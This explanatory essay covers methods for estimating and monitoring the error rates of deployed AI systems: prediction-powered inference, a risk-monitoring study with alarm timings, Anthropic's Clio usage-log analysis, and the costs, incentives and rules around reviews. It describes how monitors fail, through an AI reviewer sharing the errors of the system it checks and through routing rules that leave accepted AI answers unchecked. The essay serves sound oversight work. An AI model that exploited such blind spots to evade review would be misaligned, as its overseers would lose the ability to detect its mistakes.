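Language models can read far more files than people can, but someone has to find out how often they are wrong. A technique called prediction-powered inference combines the two. An AI reviewer reads a large number of cases, people read a small random sample, and the AI also reads that sample. Then

estimated error rate = AI's rate in the large set + (people's rate − AI's rate in the small sample)

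Suppose an AI reviewer marks 4% of 10,000 rejections as wrong. In a separate random sample of 500, it marks 4.4% as wrong and human reviewers mark 6.4%. The estimated share of wrong rejections is 4% + (6.4% − 4.4%) = 6%. If the human reviewers are right, this estimate is correct on average even when the AI is a poor reviewer, though a better AI makes it more precise.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this into a continuous alarm. They monitored a small language model as it answered questions. At each step, the correct answer was known for one question and unknown for 15. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the known answers raised the alarm at about step 530, and one that also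 used an AI reviewer raised it at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the reviewer, the alarm came at about step 450 on average.

This gain is modest. Even the best version needed 170 further steps to detect the problem, and Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, which is high if each alarm means withdrawing a model. In a test with images, a method that used no known answers never raised an alarm. The correction also requires true answers from a random sample of the cases in question, so a bank that knows the outcomes only of loans it made cannot solve the selective labels problem with an AI reviewer, however accurate.

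The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the system. Suppose 100 of a hiring model's 10,000 rejections are wrong. A reviewer that independently recognises 80% of mistakes will find 80. But if it misreads the same unusual careers as the model in 70 of the 100 cases, it will find only 80% of the other 30, or 24. The employer would then estimate an error rate of 0.24% when the true rate is 1%.

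Different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and coauthors compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Buying the AI reviewer from another supplier is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch the original system's mistakes. People should also check a random sample of the decisions the reviewer approved, because checking only its objections would miss any mistake the two systems share.

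A margin of error that covers only the cases people read leaves out mistakes in the AI answers accepted without review. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) shows this with a rule that saves money by accepting the AI's answer whenever it seems reliable and giving people the rest. In 3 of 30 trials at one setting, the rule accepted every AI answer. People read nothing, so the margin of error was zero no matter how many of the AI's answers were wrong.

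### What usage logs show

Chatbot developers can also use the conversations themselves as evidence. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries, describes each group without personal details and arranges the groups into broader topics. This lets staff see what people use the chatbot for without reading their messages. OpenAI has also used automated classification, in research by Chatterji and coauthors that Rao and colleagues cite as an example of this kind of analysis.

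Systems like Clio can reveal coordinated misuse, uses the developer did not expect, or subjects on which users keep rephrasing the same question. They are less suited to finding rare failures, because Clio leaves out very small groups to protect privacy.

A developer studying conversations with its product also can't see what happens after they end. Suppose a recruiter pastes 400 applications into a chatbot and asks for the best 30. The developer might learn that people use its product to screen applicants, which is valuable. But if the recruiter thanks the chatbot and leaves, the conversation looks like a success. The applicant ranked 212th never uses the chatbot and appears only as text in the recruiter's request. To find out whether the ranking was wrong, the developer would need the employer's later records or a separate review of the applications.

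### Who would pay for this?

Stripe had a commercial reason to let some suspicious payments through, because a wrongly blocked payment costs one of its customers a sale. The South African lender found people it could profitably lend to. An employer with 30 good applicants on its shortlist gains much less from learning that the applicant ranked 212th was also good, and most of the benefit goes to that applicant.

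Fifty hours of review at $60 an hour would cost $3,000. If the reviewers found that 1% of 10,000 rejections were wrong, the employer would have evidence of about 100 mistakes, some of which might support a discrimination claim. An employer that has received no complaints could reasonably decide that a review is not in its interest, and its lawyers might agree, even though skipping the review would be bad for the applicants.

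Privacy is a better reason for a deployer to hesitate. Reviewers may have to read private emails or medical records, and tracking outcomes means keeping records on rejected people for longer. An email provider can reduce the intrusion by asking users to check a few of their own filtered messages, and a hospital can remove names before a review. A deployer that cites privacy should still be able to say how else it would find mistakes.

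Rules can give organizations a reason to look for failures. The FDA created Sentinel because Congress required it, and has committed to maintaining it under the law that lets the agency charge drug companies fees. American banking supervisors' guidance expects banks to compare their models' outputs with actual outcomes. But Solozobov notes that neither this guidance nor the EU's AI Act specifies how to monitor a model while the outcomes are still unknown.

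Deployers could also share the work, so that each spends less time on it. If 200 employers that use the same hiring model each reread 20 random rejections, it would take each employer little more than three hours. Each would have only a 2% chance of finding an example of a fault that affects one rejection in 1,000, but together they would have a 98% chance, provided that the supplier or a regulator collected the results.
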